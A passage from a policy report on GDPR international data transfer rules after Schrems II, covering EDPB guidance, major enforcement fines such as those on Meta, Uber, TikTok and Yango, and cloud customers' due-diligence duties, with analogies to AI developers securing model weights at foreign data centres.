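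| 2. Data with identities removed, sent for analysis | Only the exporter can link records to people, and foreign authorities could not do so with other information they hold | Yes |
| 3. Data that authorities might intercept on its way to the importer | Encryption withstands both eavesdropping and tampering by the authorities concerned | Yes |
| 4. A recipient with legal protection, such as a doctor or lawyer | Local law exempts the recipient from problematic access, and the exemption covers its encryption keys | Yes |
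| 5. Processing split between countries | No processor's share reveals anyone's identity, and there is no evidence that the governments pool their access | Yes |
| 6. A cloud provider that needs readable data | The government's powers go too far and apply to the transfer in practice | None identified |
| 7. A business partner or sister company that reads the data | The government's powers go too far and apply to the transfer in practice | None identified |

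Encrypted storage passes the assessment only if the encryption can withstand the foreign government's code-breaking resources and the software implements it correctly. The encryption must also hold for as long as the data needs protecting, because an agency could copy the encrypted files now and decrypt them once it can. Most importantly, the provider must not have the keys. The EDPB notes that American companies' duty under Section 702 may extend to any keys they possess, so encryption does little against an order to a provider that holds the keys.

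Cloud processing fails for a related reason. The provider's machines must hold either the readable data or the key to it during a calculation, because an ordinary processor can add two salaries only if it has both numbers in readable form. Whoever can compel the provider can therefore obtain the data, even if it is encrypted on the network and on disk. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case, given the state of the art.

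The same reasoning applies to data other than wages, including data that is not personal. An ordinary machine can search a database, translate a text or answer a question with an AI model only if the data is readable. A customer that only stores data abroad can keep the encryption key at home, but computing there usually means giving the operator's machines the readable data. Computing is the main reason to rent a data centre full of AI chips.

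Two of the approved use cases permit some computation. The Viennese firm could replace names and account numbers with codes, keep the list of codes in Austria, and let the provider calculate net pay for unnamed employees. That might work for a company with thousands of staff on similar wages, but it would work badly for a firm of ten, where the highest salary obviously belongs to the director. The EDPB warns that details of someone's economic or social identity can identify them even without a name. Alternatively, the exporter could split the data between processors in different countries, which then compute jointly without any of them seeing all of it. This requires cryptographic techniques that are much slower than ordinary computing.

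The EDPB did not rule out that technology might eventually allow cloud processing without readable access to the data. Confidential computing aims to do this, but it is not among the seven use cases.

### How far the likelihood of access counts

Use cases 6 and 7 fail only where the excessive powers apply to the transfer in practice. The result of step 3 can therefore determine whether an exporter may use a foreign cloud provider at all. The consultation on the draft led to a dispute about what the exporter may consider at that step.

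According to a comparison of EDPB drafts, the draft's summary told exporters that, where a country had no legislation on government access, they should look at objective factors and "not rely on subjective factors such as the likelihood" of such access. Business groups objected to the approach behind this wording. SPCR, the Czech industry confederation, argued that the judgment and the GDPR both follow a risk-based approach, so an exporter should weigh how likely a government is to ask for the data, although experience could not be the only factor. The Asia Cloud Computing Association's *Comments to the European Data Protection Board (“EDPB”) on Recommendations 01/2020* (2020) complained that an importer who might fall under certain security laws would need technical measures even where access was unlikely.

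DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, also objected that preventing all access might be impossible, because even end-to-end encrypted services leave some information about each message readable so that they can deliver it. The data protection officer of VDAB, the Flemish employment service, asked whether use case 6 left companies any room to accept a risk or whether such a transfer was simply a violation. CCIA (2020), another technology trade association, called the assessment of foreign law an unprecedented burden that could lead to inconsistent results.

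Two payroll firms using the same provider could read the same statute and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody would notice until a regulator looked at their files. The CJEU anticipated that national regulators might disagree and noted that they can refer the matter to the EDPB, which can issue a binding decision. Exporters have no similar procedure for resolving their disagreements. The EDPB does let them reuse an assessment for the same type of data and the same country.

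The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, supported the draft's general direction in its *Comments on EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools*.

Both readings find some support in the judgment. The court was concerned with laws that allow authorities to interfere with people's rights, which suggests that the existence of the power is what matters. Yet it also referred to the law "and practices in force" and to the effective protection of data in practice, which suggests that an unused power matters less. A practical argument for the strict reading is that surveillance orders are often secret, so an exporter's estimate of their likelihood may reflect only how well the government conceals them.

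The final version partly met the critics' objections and dropped the sentence about subjective factors. *International data transfers* (2021), a notice from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, lists the new emphasis on examining foreign authorities' practices among the main changes. An exporter facing a problematic law can now proceed without supplementary measures if it has no reason to believe that authorities will apply the law to its data or its importer. It must demonstrate this in a detailed report, using evidence that includes the experience of other companies in the sector. Even then, it must protect the data in transit if the authorities could intercept it without involving the importer.

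This is narrower than a risk assessment. If the intelligence service in the payroll example obtained the records of one cloud customer in ten thousand each year, a risk-based reading would let the firm weigh that small chance against the limited harm of a leaked payslip and decide to go ahead. Under the final Recommendations, the firm would have to show that the service does not apply the law to data like the firm's, which it could not do if payroll firms were among the customers affected. The EDPB also defines objective information as evidence from past experience, "not assumptions about potential events and risks". The frequency of past access can therefore help show whether a law reaches a certain kind of data, but no percentage is low enough for the exporter to ignore the law.

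The standard clauses, which the Commission adopted two weeks before the final Recommendations, take a similar position. A footnote to Clause 14 lets the parties rely on their own experience of government requests if the records cover a representative period, senior management certifies them, and public information supports them. But the clauses require the parties to warrant that they have no reason to believe there is a problem, while the EDPB wants the exporter to demonstrate that the law will not apply. This difference matters when surveillance is secret, because a company that knows very little could sign the warranty in good faith but could not meet the EDPB's standard.

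What the authorities do in practice can also count against a country. If the legislation meets EU standards but the authorities clearly do not follow it, the exporter must add effective measures or stop the transfer. If there is no relevant legislation, the exporter cannot assume the data is safe and must look for signs of what the authorities do. In a country without independent oversight reports or published court cases, the only detailed account may come from the importer, and the EDPB does not accept the importer's word as sufficient by itself.

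## Fines for transfers inside one corporate group

The EDPB can tell exporters how to assess a country, but national regulators decide whether an exporter did it properly. When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the regulator where it has its main European office leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute. Large foreign technology companies often put their European headquarters in Ireland or the Netherlands, so the biggest fines for transfers have come from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the Dutch data protection authority.

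### Uber and Telemach: no valid contract

The Uber case began in France. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a human rights group complained on behalf of 172 drivers, and the French regulator forwarded the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, which opened an investigation in April 2021. Uber's Dutch headquarters was sending drivers' data to the United States. According to *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a 290 million fine*, by the law firm Linklaters, this included location data, payment details, identity documents and even criminal and medical records.

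The regulator found that Uber had used neither the standard contractual clauses nor any other proper transfer tool after August 2021. Uber had some reason not to use the clauses. The Commission had rewritten them that year for importers that the GDPR did not already cover, whereas the GDPR applied directly to Uber's American parent. The Commission had not provided an alternative contract for such importers, but the regulator did not accept that this excused Uber from protecting the data some other way.

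The Dutch regulator decided on the fine on 22 July 2024, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA imposes a fine of 290 million euro on Uber*, and announced it in August. The provisions at issue included the GDPR's Article 49 exceptions for specific situations, which did not justify the transfers. The EDPB lists the fine as the only measure. An order to stop the transfers would have achieved little, because a new adequacy decision for the United States had been available since July 2023. Uber said it would appeal, and SecurityWeek's *Uber to Appeal €290 Million GDPR Fine* reported that the process could take up to four years, with the fine suspended in the meantime.

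The Croatian regulator, AZOP, described a similar failure in *Administrative Fine of EUR 4.5 Million Imposed on a Telecommunications Operator* (2025). AZOP did not name the operator, but the Croatian business magazine Lider (2025) identified it as Telemach. A company in the same group maintained Telemach's customer software from Serbia, which has no adequacy decision. That company had administrator rights over the whole customer database of 847,862 records, which included names, addresses, personal identification numbers and some bank account numbers.

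The two companies had signed standard clauses in April 2020. Those clauses stopped being valid on 27 December 2022, when the Commission's transition period ended, and Telemach did not replace them. It also had not assessed the risks of the transfer, which AZOP said it should have done before sending any data. In its privacy policy, Telemach told customers only that their data "may" go to third countries.

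The €4.5 million fine also covers breaches unrelated to Serbia, such as copying employees' identity cards, and AZOP did not say how much each one contributed. One of these breaches resembles the problem of checking a data centre more closely than the transfer does. Telemach had hired a telemarketing contractor that lacked even basic security measures, and AZOP faulted Telemach for not checking the contractor's actual controls first, regardless of the law in the contractor's country. Telemach rejected the fine, according to Lider, and had 30 days to challenge it in court.

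### Meta: safeguards that could not change American law

After Schrems II, Meta's Irish company continued to send Facebook users' data to the United States under the standard contractual clauses and added safeguards of its own. It argued that these measures, together with American law and practice, protected the data well enough.

The DPC opened its inquiry in August 2020, a month after the judgment, and announced its decision on 22 May 2023, almost ten years after Max Schrems first complained. It found that Meta's arrangements did not address the risks the CJEU had identified. Meta's American parent was subject to Section 702, which the court had already found excessive, and Meta's extra safeguards did not make up for that.

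The DPC's draft of July 2022 proposed suspending the transfers without a fine. Regulators in several other countries objected, and in April 2023 the EDPB instructed the DPC to impose one. The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that time. It also ordered Meta to suspend future transfers within five months and, within six, to stop unlawfully storing or otherwise processing the data already in the United States. The July 2023 adequacy decision gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers before either deadline.

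Meta challenged the decision in court. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines that the DPC had levied, because a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. Meta's fine alone is 60 times the amount paid, so it was still outstanding in September 2026.

### TikTok: an assessment with a gap in it

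The DPC's case against TikTok is the most informative for a verification duty because the company had produced a written assessment of a country whose surveillance laws the CJEU had not judged. The DPC opened the inquiry on 14 September 2021, according to Mulcahy (2025), the High Court judge who later heard TikTok's appeal. No user complaint prompted it, but TikTok had told the DPC during routine supervision that staff in China could remotely open European users' data, which the company said it stored on servers in Singapore and the United States.

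The commissioners reached their decision on 30 April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited*, 2025). Two days later, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that the €530 million fine consisted of €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for TikTok's 2021 privacy policy, which had neither named China nor explained the remote access. TikTok corrected the policy in December 2022, while the inquiry was still running.

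TikTok had signed the standard clauses and assessed Chinese law, identifying laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence work that differed materially from EU standards. Under the EDPB's procedure, TikTok should then have either adopted safeguards that worked against these laws or shown that the laws did not apply to its data.

According to the Data Protection Commission's summary of the decision, TikTok argued that the problematic Chinese laws did not apply because its servers were in Singapore and the United States, and Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to hand over data stored outside China. The DPC answered that remote access brings the data to China anyway. When an engineer in Beijing opens a record, a computer in Beijing processes it. TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice affected data at that point, so it could not choose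 suitable safeguards or show that they worked.

According to a summary of the decision by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, TikTok's encryption and other measures were general protections against unauthorised access. They did not prevent access that Chinese law made possible, because engineers who need readable data to do their work can also be ordered to hand it over. The DPC did not have to establish that any Chinese official had obtained a record, because the breach was TikTok's failure to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data was safe.

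An AI developer could make the same mistake. If its weights are in a Norwegian data centre but a support team in another country can log in to the servers, an assessment of Norwegian law covers only part of the risk.

### The servers TikTok did not know about

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it stored no European user data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that a limited amount had in fact been on Chinese servers. The DPC sent its draft decision to the other regulators on 21 February, and they raised no objections. TikTok reported the error in April, shortly before the final decision, and said that it had since deleted the data.

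The DPC said it was considering further action, and MLex's *TikTok’s €530m fine for data transfers to China published in full* (2025) mentions the new investigation that followed. The discovery weakened TikTok's defence, because its argument about Chinese law depended on where the data was. It also shows a limit of supervision through documents. The DPC had spent more than three years on an inquiry into TikTok's transfers to China, and it learned about the Chinese servers only because TikTok told it. The AI Office would likewise depend on developers to disclose such facts, and developers would depend on their hosts.

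### What the Irish courts decided

TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and the High Court rejected most of them on 3 June 2026. In the central dispute, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), TikTok argued that after Schrems II an exporter only had to satisfy itself that the data was adequately protected. The court considered this unworkable. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate compliance, so if the law requires an assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". A regulator may therefore examine whether the assessment proves what the company claims.

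The court also held that the DPC did not need to study Chinese law itself, and that a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough to establish a breach. This makes a verification duty much easier to enforce. The AI Office, for example, would not need a specialist in the surveillance law of every country where developers rent chips. It could check whether the evidence in a developer's file supported the conclusion. But a breach found this way would establish only that the developer had not shown the host to be safe. The host might still be secure, and a developer with a better-written file might be using a less secure one.

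The court cancelled the DPC's corrective orders, including the order to stop the transfers, and sent the question of remedy back to the DPC. It found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. The DPC had also failed to explain why the privacy measures in Project Clover, TikTok's programme for protecting European data, did not justify a different order. Neither error affected the finding of a breach, but both might have affected the remedy.

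The finding of a breach stands, but reports differ on the fine. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 June that the court had left the fine standing. Mulcahy (2026) gave a separate judgment on the fines that same day, in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*. Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the Irish court had yet to decide the appeal against the fine and that the CJEU would give guidance first.

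### Yango: failure to prove that Russia had no access

Yango is a taxi app that operated in Finland and Norway. Its Dutch company, MLU B.V., belongs to the Russian technology group Yandex. Meduza's *Yandex subsidiary fined for transferring Yango taxi users’ personal data to Russia* (2026) reported that the Dutch, Finnish and Norwegian regulators jointly decided on the fine after an investigation that began in 2023.

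The same year, Russia was about to give its security services access to taxi passengers' data. Finland and Norway temporarily suspended transfers of this data to Russia, as IAPP's *Finland, Norway ban taxi customer data transfers to Russia* reported. They could do this because the GDPR lets a national regulator take provisional measures on its own territory in urgent cases, without waiting for the lead regulator. This was the quickest official response in any of the five cases, and it followed a change in Russian law rather than a completed investigation.

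In its final decision on 1 April 2026, the Dutch regulator fined MLU €100 million and immediately banned transfers of Finnish and Norwegian users' data to any recipient in Russia, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A summary on the news aggregator Ground News reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the company had not proved that the Russian authorities could not access the data. As with TikTok, the burden of proof was on the exporter. MLU said it had acted in good faith and planned to appeal. It had already left the Nordic market in 2025, so the permanent ban had little practical effect.

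### Time, orders and appeals

| Company and regulator | What was missing | Fine | Opening to decision | Order on transfers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Ireland | Safeguards that made up for US surveillance law | €1.2 billion | August 2020 to May 2023 | Suspend within five months; overtaken by an adequacy decision | In court; fine unpaid in September 2026 |
| Uber, Netherlands | Any transfer tool after August 2021 | €290 million | April 2021 to July 2024 | None | Announced in 2024; can take four years |
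| TikTok, Ireland | An adequate assessment of Chinese law as it affects remote access | €530 million | September 2021 to April 2025 | Comply within six months or suspend; cancelled and sent back in June 2026 | Breaches upheld; fine undecided in July 2026 |
| Yango, Netherlands | Proof that Russian authorities could not access the data | €100 million | 2023 to April 2026 | Immediate ban | Planned |
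| Telemach, Croatia | A contract after December 2022, and any risk assessment | €4.5 million, including other breaches | Opening date not announced | None announced | Fine rejected by the company; 30 days to go to court |

Regulators have mostly punished basic failures. Uber had no legal tool for its transfers, and Telemach let its contract lapse and never made an assessment. TikTok made one, but its own findings about Chinese law contradicted the conclusion it needed. Meta's conclusion conflicted with what the CJEU had already said about the United States. No regulator in these cases fined a company that had investigated a country thoroughly and reached a defensible but mistaken view. Regulators might treat such an honest error strictly or leniently, and this uncertainty matters for developers because they would often have to judge hosts on incomplete evidence.

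The inquiries with known dates took between roughly two and a half and three and a half years. A long inquiry can still be useful when data flows continuously, as it did at Meta and TikTok, because the regulator can still change later transfers. But a training run would be long over by the time a regulator finished a similar inquiry into the host, and anyone who wanted to copy the weights would have had years to do it.

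Orders to stop transfers have held up less well than the findings behind them. TikTok asked the High Court to pause the order against it until the appeal was over, and The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025) reports the company's estimate of the damage. The court granted the pause in November 2025, subject to conditions. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes the judge as saying that the evidence of TikTok's losses was "robust", while harm to users' rights was "far from certain".

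The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 that the pause should remain for the short time until the High Court ruled, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The law firm Matheson reads the court's judgment as making a pause harder to get for future applicants, who must show a strong case. By then TikTok had continued its transfers for a year after the DPC's decision, and the June ruling allowed it to keep doing so while the DPC reconsidered.

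A developer facing an order to leave its host could present similar evidence. Moving a large training run to another site could take months, and the developer would lose revenue throughout. The regulator could argue, as the DPC could not, that the harm would be permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. The Irish courts regarded the risk to TikTok's users as limited and temporary. The regulator would still have to persuade a judge that theft from this particular host was likely, and a gap in the developer's file would not be enough.

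### Who controlled the importer

In all five cases the data went to companies in the exporter's own group. Meta's Irish company and Uber's Dutch one sent it to their American parents. Staff of TikTok's group companies in China accessed it remotely, and Telemach's Serbian affiliate maintained the database. Yango's operator, a Yandex subsidiary, sent data to Russia, although the Dutch ban also covered recipients outside the group.

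Common ownership makes a verification duty much easier to meet. Group management can order the importer to hand over its access logs, remove an engineer's permissions or move a support team to another country. The missing contracts at Uber and Telemach needed signatures from two companies under the same owner. Even Meta's Irish subsidiary, which could not change American law, knew what its parent's systems did with the data.

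The exporter does not always have this power. An Irish subsidiary cannot give orders to its American parent and may have to rely on what the parent chooses to tell it. The GDPR partly makes up for this by letting regulators base fines on the whole group's worldwide turnover, so the parent that controls the importer also stands to lose money.

A developer that rents from an independent host cannot instruct the host's managers or read its internal records without permission, and a fine on the developer costs the host nothing unless their contract says otherwise. But unlike Meta's Irish company, the developer can take its business elsewhere. That threat is strongest before the developer signs the lease and much weaker once its training run depends on the building.

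TikTok gave the regulator the wrong location for data on the Chinese servers, even though its own group owned the systems. A developer would be asking similar questions about another company's systems. The fines show that regulators can punish a company for a poor assessment, but they offer little evidence about whether an exporter can get reliable answers from an importer it does not own.

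## Exporters who depend on an outside cloud provider

Many companies send personal data abroad to providers they do not own, such as cloud hosts and software suppliers. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Schrems II Impact Survey Report* (2020), 92 percent of 166 companies using the standard contractual clauses did so to outsource a process or service. These customers do not control the provider, just as an AI developer does not control a data centre it rents, but a regulator can hold them responsible for what the provider does.

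### How far a customer answers for its provider

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a cloud provider usually acts as its processor. Article 28 lets a controller use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate protection. The two must sign a contract that allows the controller to audit the processor, and the processor needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor. These rules apply even if the data never leaves Europe.

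A regulator can also fine the controller for what the processor does. The CJEU held this in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), a case about a mobile app that a company developed for Lithuania's public health centre. The controller must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it cannot be fined if the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way the controller could not reasonably have consented to.

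Under a similar rule for model weights, a regulator could not fine a developer for its host's secret sale of a copy, since the host would have acted for its own purposes. It could still fine the developer for choosing the host carelessly, which is a separate breach. If the host protected the weights poorly while doing the job it was hired to do, an exception would be less likely to apply, so the developer might have to answer for that failure.

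In July 2024 the Danish regulator asked the EDPB how far down a chain of providers a controller has to look. Suppose a hospital stores patient records with a cloud provider, which hires a maintenance firm, which in turn hires a support company outside Europe. Under the EDPB's answer, *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the hospital must always have the name, address and contact person of all three companies readily available, and must verify that each one offers sufficient guarantees. How thoroughly it checks depends on the risk, so health records require more checking than a mailing list.

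The hospital can send questionnaires, read certificates and audit reports from trustworthy third parties, or visit the sites. It does not have to collect every contract between the companies in the chain, but it should check a sample and ask for a particular contract if it has doubts, for instance after a data breach. The EDPB also notes that a contract clause cannot prove that anyone carries it out.

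The maintenance firm is the exporter when it sends records to the support company, and it writes the transfer impact assessment. The hospital may rely on the assessment but must ask for more information if it seems incomplete or inaccurate. The hospital remains responsible for the transfer even if it has little practical control over which sub-processors the cloud provider hires.

This arrangement spares the customer from researching every country itself. But the customer will notice a mistake only if the document looks wrong or something else contradicts it, and the company that wrote the document usually knows far more about the facts than the customer does.

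### Customers that regulators penalised

Google Analytics, a tool for analysing website traffic, led to the largest group of cases. Website owners who use it send data about their visitors to Google in the United States. In August 2020, a month after the Schrems II judgment, noyb (2020) filed 101 complaints against European companies that used it or Facebook Connect. Regulators in Austria, France and Italy later found that using Google Analytics broke the GDPR, according to noyb, but the first fines came from Sweden.

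The Swedish regulator, IMY, announced its decisions on four companies in *Companies must stop using Google Analytics* (2023). It found that the technical safeguards all four had added to the standard clauses were insufficient. It fined the telecoms operator Tele2 SEK 12 million, about €1 million, and the online retailer CDON SEK 300,000. It did not fine the retailer Coop or the newspaper Dagens Industri, which had taken more extensive protective measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in IMY investigation into Google Analytics usage*. One company had already stopped using Google Analytics, and IMY ordered the other three to stop.

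Tele2 relied partly on truncation, which removes the last part of a visitor's IP address so that it no longer identifies a single internet connection. According to Lewis Silkin's *Swedish regulator issues first €1m fine for unlawful EU-US transfers* (2023), Tele2 did not make clear whether this happened before or after the data reached the United States. If it happened afterwards, the full address was in the United States at least briefly, where an intelligence agency might obtain it. Tele2 therefore had to prove when truncation happened in a service that another company had designed.

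Coop and Dagens Industri avoided fines because they took extra care, but their transfers were still unlawful. Under a verification duty that worked this way, a developer that tried to protect its weights at an unsuitable host would avoid a fine but would still have to leave that host.

The Portuguese regulator penalised a customer, the national statistics institute INE, for choosing its provider badly. INE had hired the American company Cloudflare to run the online questionnaire for the 2021 census. After complaints, the regulator gave INE 12 hours to suspend data transfers to the United States and other countries without adequate protection, according to the EDPB's *Census 2021* (2021). The regulator could act this quickly because the order went to a public body in its own country.

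In November 2022 the regulator found five infringements. According to DLA Piper's *Portuguese Data Protection Authority fines the National Institute of Statistics* (2022), one was a failure of due diligence in choosing Cloudflare. INE had accepted a standard contract without assessing whether its substance met Article 28. The Portugal News (2022) reported that the regulator reduced five fines totalling €6.5 million to a single fine of €4.3 million, noting that INE had no earlier infringements. The fine was more than twice INE's 2021 surplus of almost €1.8 million, according to the newspaper Expresso (2022), and INE said it would go to court. The fine also covered other failures, such as collecting data on health and religion without a legal basis, so it does not show how large a fine for poor due diligence alone would be.

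Spain's regulator fined the energy company Endesa €6.1 million, including €500,000 for weak transfer impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Transfer Impact Assessments Are Far From Obsolete*. Endesa had noted that the destination country had a data protection authority but did not analyse the authority's powers. It also wrote too little about the country's laws and practices, including any rules that forced companies to give data to the authorities. Endesa objected that there was no consensus on how to carry out such an assessment, but the regulator rejected this.

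The regulator came across the assessments while investigating a data breach at Endesa. Employees of Endesa's marketing contractors had been selling login details for its customer databases, which covered six million people. Endesa reported the breach in February 2022, and the regulator did not ask for its transfer documents until 16 months later. Better research on foreign law would not have stopped the employees from selling the login details. A developer could likewise analyze the host state's surveillance powers well and still lose its model weights to a badly supervised contractor.

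### What ordinary customers do

Enforcement cases are weak evidence of how most customers behave. The best evidence comes from a joint check of public bodies' cloud use by 22 data protection regulators in 2022, reported in the EDPB's *2022 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2023). The regulators agreed on a questionnaire and contacted 98 bodies, including ministries, health services and central purchasing agencies. Of these, 87 used cloud services or planned to do so by the end of the year.

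| What the body had done | Bodies, out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Asked its data protection officer for advice | 48 |
| Made a general risk analysis | 41 |
| Monitored technical and organisational measures | 36 |
| Made a data protection impact assessment | 32 |
| Analysed transfers to third countries within that assessment | 21 |
| Asked the regulator for advice | 11 |

A data protection impact assessment is a written study that the GDPR requires before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The EDPB thought many public bodies' cloud services would need one, but often could not tell why a body had not carried one out. Some bodies carried out theirs only after they had started using the service.

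The 21 bodies that analysed transfers are about a quarter of the group, but this is not quite a compliance rate, because some of the others may have sent no data abroad or analysed their transfers in a separate document. The sample was also not random, because each regulator chose whom to contact. On the other hand, the bodies were answering their own regulator, so they had a reason to present their work favourably.

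Evidence on private companies is older and weaker. The DIGITALEUROPE survey collected 292 responses three to four months after Schrems II. Of the companies estimated to use the standard clauses, 52 percent had reassessed them, and 92 percent of those described the cost as moderate or high. A quarter of all respondents, and 39 percent of small and medium-sized companies, appeared not to know that they were sending data outside the EU, even though most of the people answering were privacy or compliance professionals.

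The survey's organisers were business associations that considered the EDPB's draft guidance unworkable, and almost half of the responses came from members of digital trade associations. They may have had an interest in emphasising the cost. Lobbying is a less likely explanation for the large number of companies that did not know about their own transfers, because that finding embarrasses the members.

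Between July and September 2020, noyb's staff and members wrote to 33 companies whose services they used, asking where their data went, on what legal basis, and whether American surveillance law covered the recipients. According to noyb's *Companies can't say how they comply with CJEU ruling* (2020), Airbnb, Netflix and WhatsApp did not reply, and other companies pointed to their privacy policies. Slack wrote that it did not "voluntarily" give governments access to data, which left open whether a government could compel it to. Microsoft answered every question, and Virgin Media sent a copy of its standard clauses. Companies had one week to reply, and the requests came from a campaign group soon after the CJEU ruling, so the replies are better evidence of how unprepared companies were in 2020 than of what they do now.

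DSIT's *UKBDS 2024 International data transfer qualitative research findings* (2025), a more recent British study, suggests why a signed contract may not mean much. For the study, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 22 businesses that transferred data abroad. They often used legal transfer tools because a contract required it, and their knowledge of the tools varied. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

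There are no good data on whether transfer impact assessments are accurate. These studies count documents and answers, and none compared a sample of assessments with what the providers did with the data. Such a comparison would require access to the providers' systems, which the customers do not have either.

### Where the checks break down

Many customers cannot negotiate. In most cases in the 2022 check, public bodies told regulators that they had to accept the provider's fixed contract or do without the service. Some had no proper contract, even though the provider was already handling their data. The EDPB does not accept weak bargaining power as an excuse. A customer that freely accepts a provider's terms and uses the service also accepts full responsibility for complying with the GDPR.

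A cloud provider's contract terms can remove much of the protection the customer needs. In one contract, the provider promised to keep data in the region the customer had selected, except as necessary to provide the service or comply with "the law or binding order of a governmental body". In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said such a clause does not in itself breach Article 28, but is unlikely to be enough for data sent outside the EEA. The clause also does not count as an instruction from the customer, so the provider cannot claim that the customer told it to obey foreign governments.

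Some of the public bodies in the 2022 check said that cloud providers generally did not allow audits, despite the controller's legal right to them. They also had difficulty getting the results of third-party audits or having those auditors look at a particular issue. Most bodies checked their provider periodically, usually once a year, by reading its certification reports and the documents on its website. The regulators found that public authorities generally did not inspect providers directly.

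A developer that leases an entire data centre has enough bargaining power to make access for its own inspectors a condition of the lease. A smaller developer that rents a few racks or buys computing time by the hour would probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, even though theft is a greater danger on shared sites.

Customers also rely on assessments written by the provider they are supposed to be assessing. In the 2022 check, some bodies relied completely on the provider's security measures. When providers supplied a risk assessment, it usually covered information security and not the risks to the people whose data they held, because they did not know how the customer was using the data. Similarly, an AI host can describe its locks, cameras and staff screening, but it may not know how dangerous a tenant's model is or who would want to steal it. The host also has a commercial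 reason to say little about its own government's powers.

Many customers then repeat the same analysis. The regulators repeatedly found that the public bodies' services relied on the same few providers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but each body was responsible for studying its own provider and the laws that applied to that provider. The four Swedish companies likewise each had to justify using the same Google tool, which was subject to the same American law.

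Repetition has some value if the customers work independently, because one of them may notice something the others missed. If they all copy the provider's text, this benefit disappears and any mistake in the text appears in every file. A regulator comparing the files might then wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

Customers can avoid some of this work by assessing a provider together. In the Netherlands, specialised managers negotiate terms with the large cloud providers for the whole central government, and each ministry then decides whether to use the service. The EDPB recommends that central purchasing agencies assess services before offering them to public bodies. It also urges public bodies to use information that others have published about their negotiations. Each customer still has to examine its own use of the service, since the same contract may cover meeting schedules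 at one body and medical files at another.

Sub-processors are often the least visible part of the arrangement. When regulators asked about them, many public bodies gave no information or referred to a list on the provider's website, which shows the companies the provider may use but not which ones handle a particular customer's data. Several providers announced changes to their sub-processors in a newsletter or on a web page, and a customer that objected could often only end the contract. Two years later, the EDPB's opinion required controllers to know every company in the chain but gave them no new power to make a provider name those companies.

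The 2022 check also found that only a few of the bodies knew that telemetry was leaving Europe. Telemetry is data that cloud providers collect about how people use a service, such as access rights, settings and usage statistics, and it can reveal when an individual employee works. In most cases, the bodies asked the provider for precise information only because regulators were investigating.

An AI developer could miss the equivalent transfers at its host. If it rents capacity from Nebius that Nebius has rented from Humain, the developer could not learn from a list of Nebius's suppliers which building holds its weights. Monitoring data from the machines might also go to an equipment maker or a support company in another country. It would not contain the weights, but it could help an intruder work out where they are and when the developer moves them.

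### The Commission's contract with Microsoft

The European Commission, which wrote the standard contract that other exporters use, had several of these problems itself as a customer. It bought Microsoft 365, a package of email, document and meeting software that runs in Microsoft's cloud. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, began an investigation in May 2021. These institutions have their own regulation, which closely resembles the GDPR.

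In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken the rules on the purposes for which Microsoft could use personal data, on transfers abroad and on unauthorised disclosures. Several infringements concerned "all processing operations" in the Commission's use of the software, according to ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use*. The EDPS gave the Commission until December 2024 to stop the unlawful transfers and renegotiate its contract. The Commission and Microsoft both appealed, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

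The contract changed, as the head of the EDPS explained in a July 2025 letter to the Commission, Wiewiórowski (2025), *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*. The amended terms state which recipients may receive the Commission's data, in which countries and for what purposes. Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors must follow the Commission's instructions on these points. For data processed inside the EEA, only EU or member state law can now stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a demand for disclosure.

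Microsoft also finished its EU Data Boundary, which keeps customers' data in Europe with some exceptions, and promised to base more of the relevant staff and data centres in the EU. The EDPS concluded that the Commission now controlled what happened when it used the software, and closed the case.

Smaller customers can also benefit when a large customer negotiates better terms. The Commission negotiates with Microsoft on behalf of the EU institutions, and it made the improved terms available to others that buy the software under the same agreement, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). AI developers that rent from the same host could similarly share terms on inspection and incident reporting, if competition law let them negotiate together.

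Regulators do not always get so clear a result. German regulators decided in September 2020 to seek changes from Microsoft in direct talks. Microsoft updated its data protection terms in 2022, but the regulators concluded that November that the terms still did not make clear when Microsoft was using data for its own purposes. In the Commission's case, by contrast, the EDPS could order the customer to stop certain transfers. This also put pressure on Microsoft, which risked losing part of a prominent customer's business.

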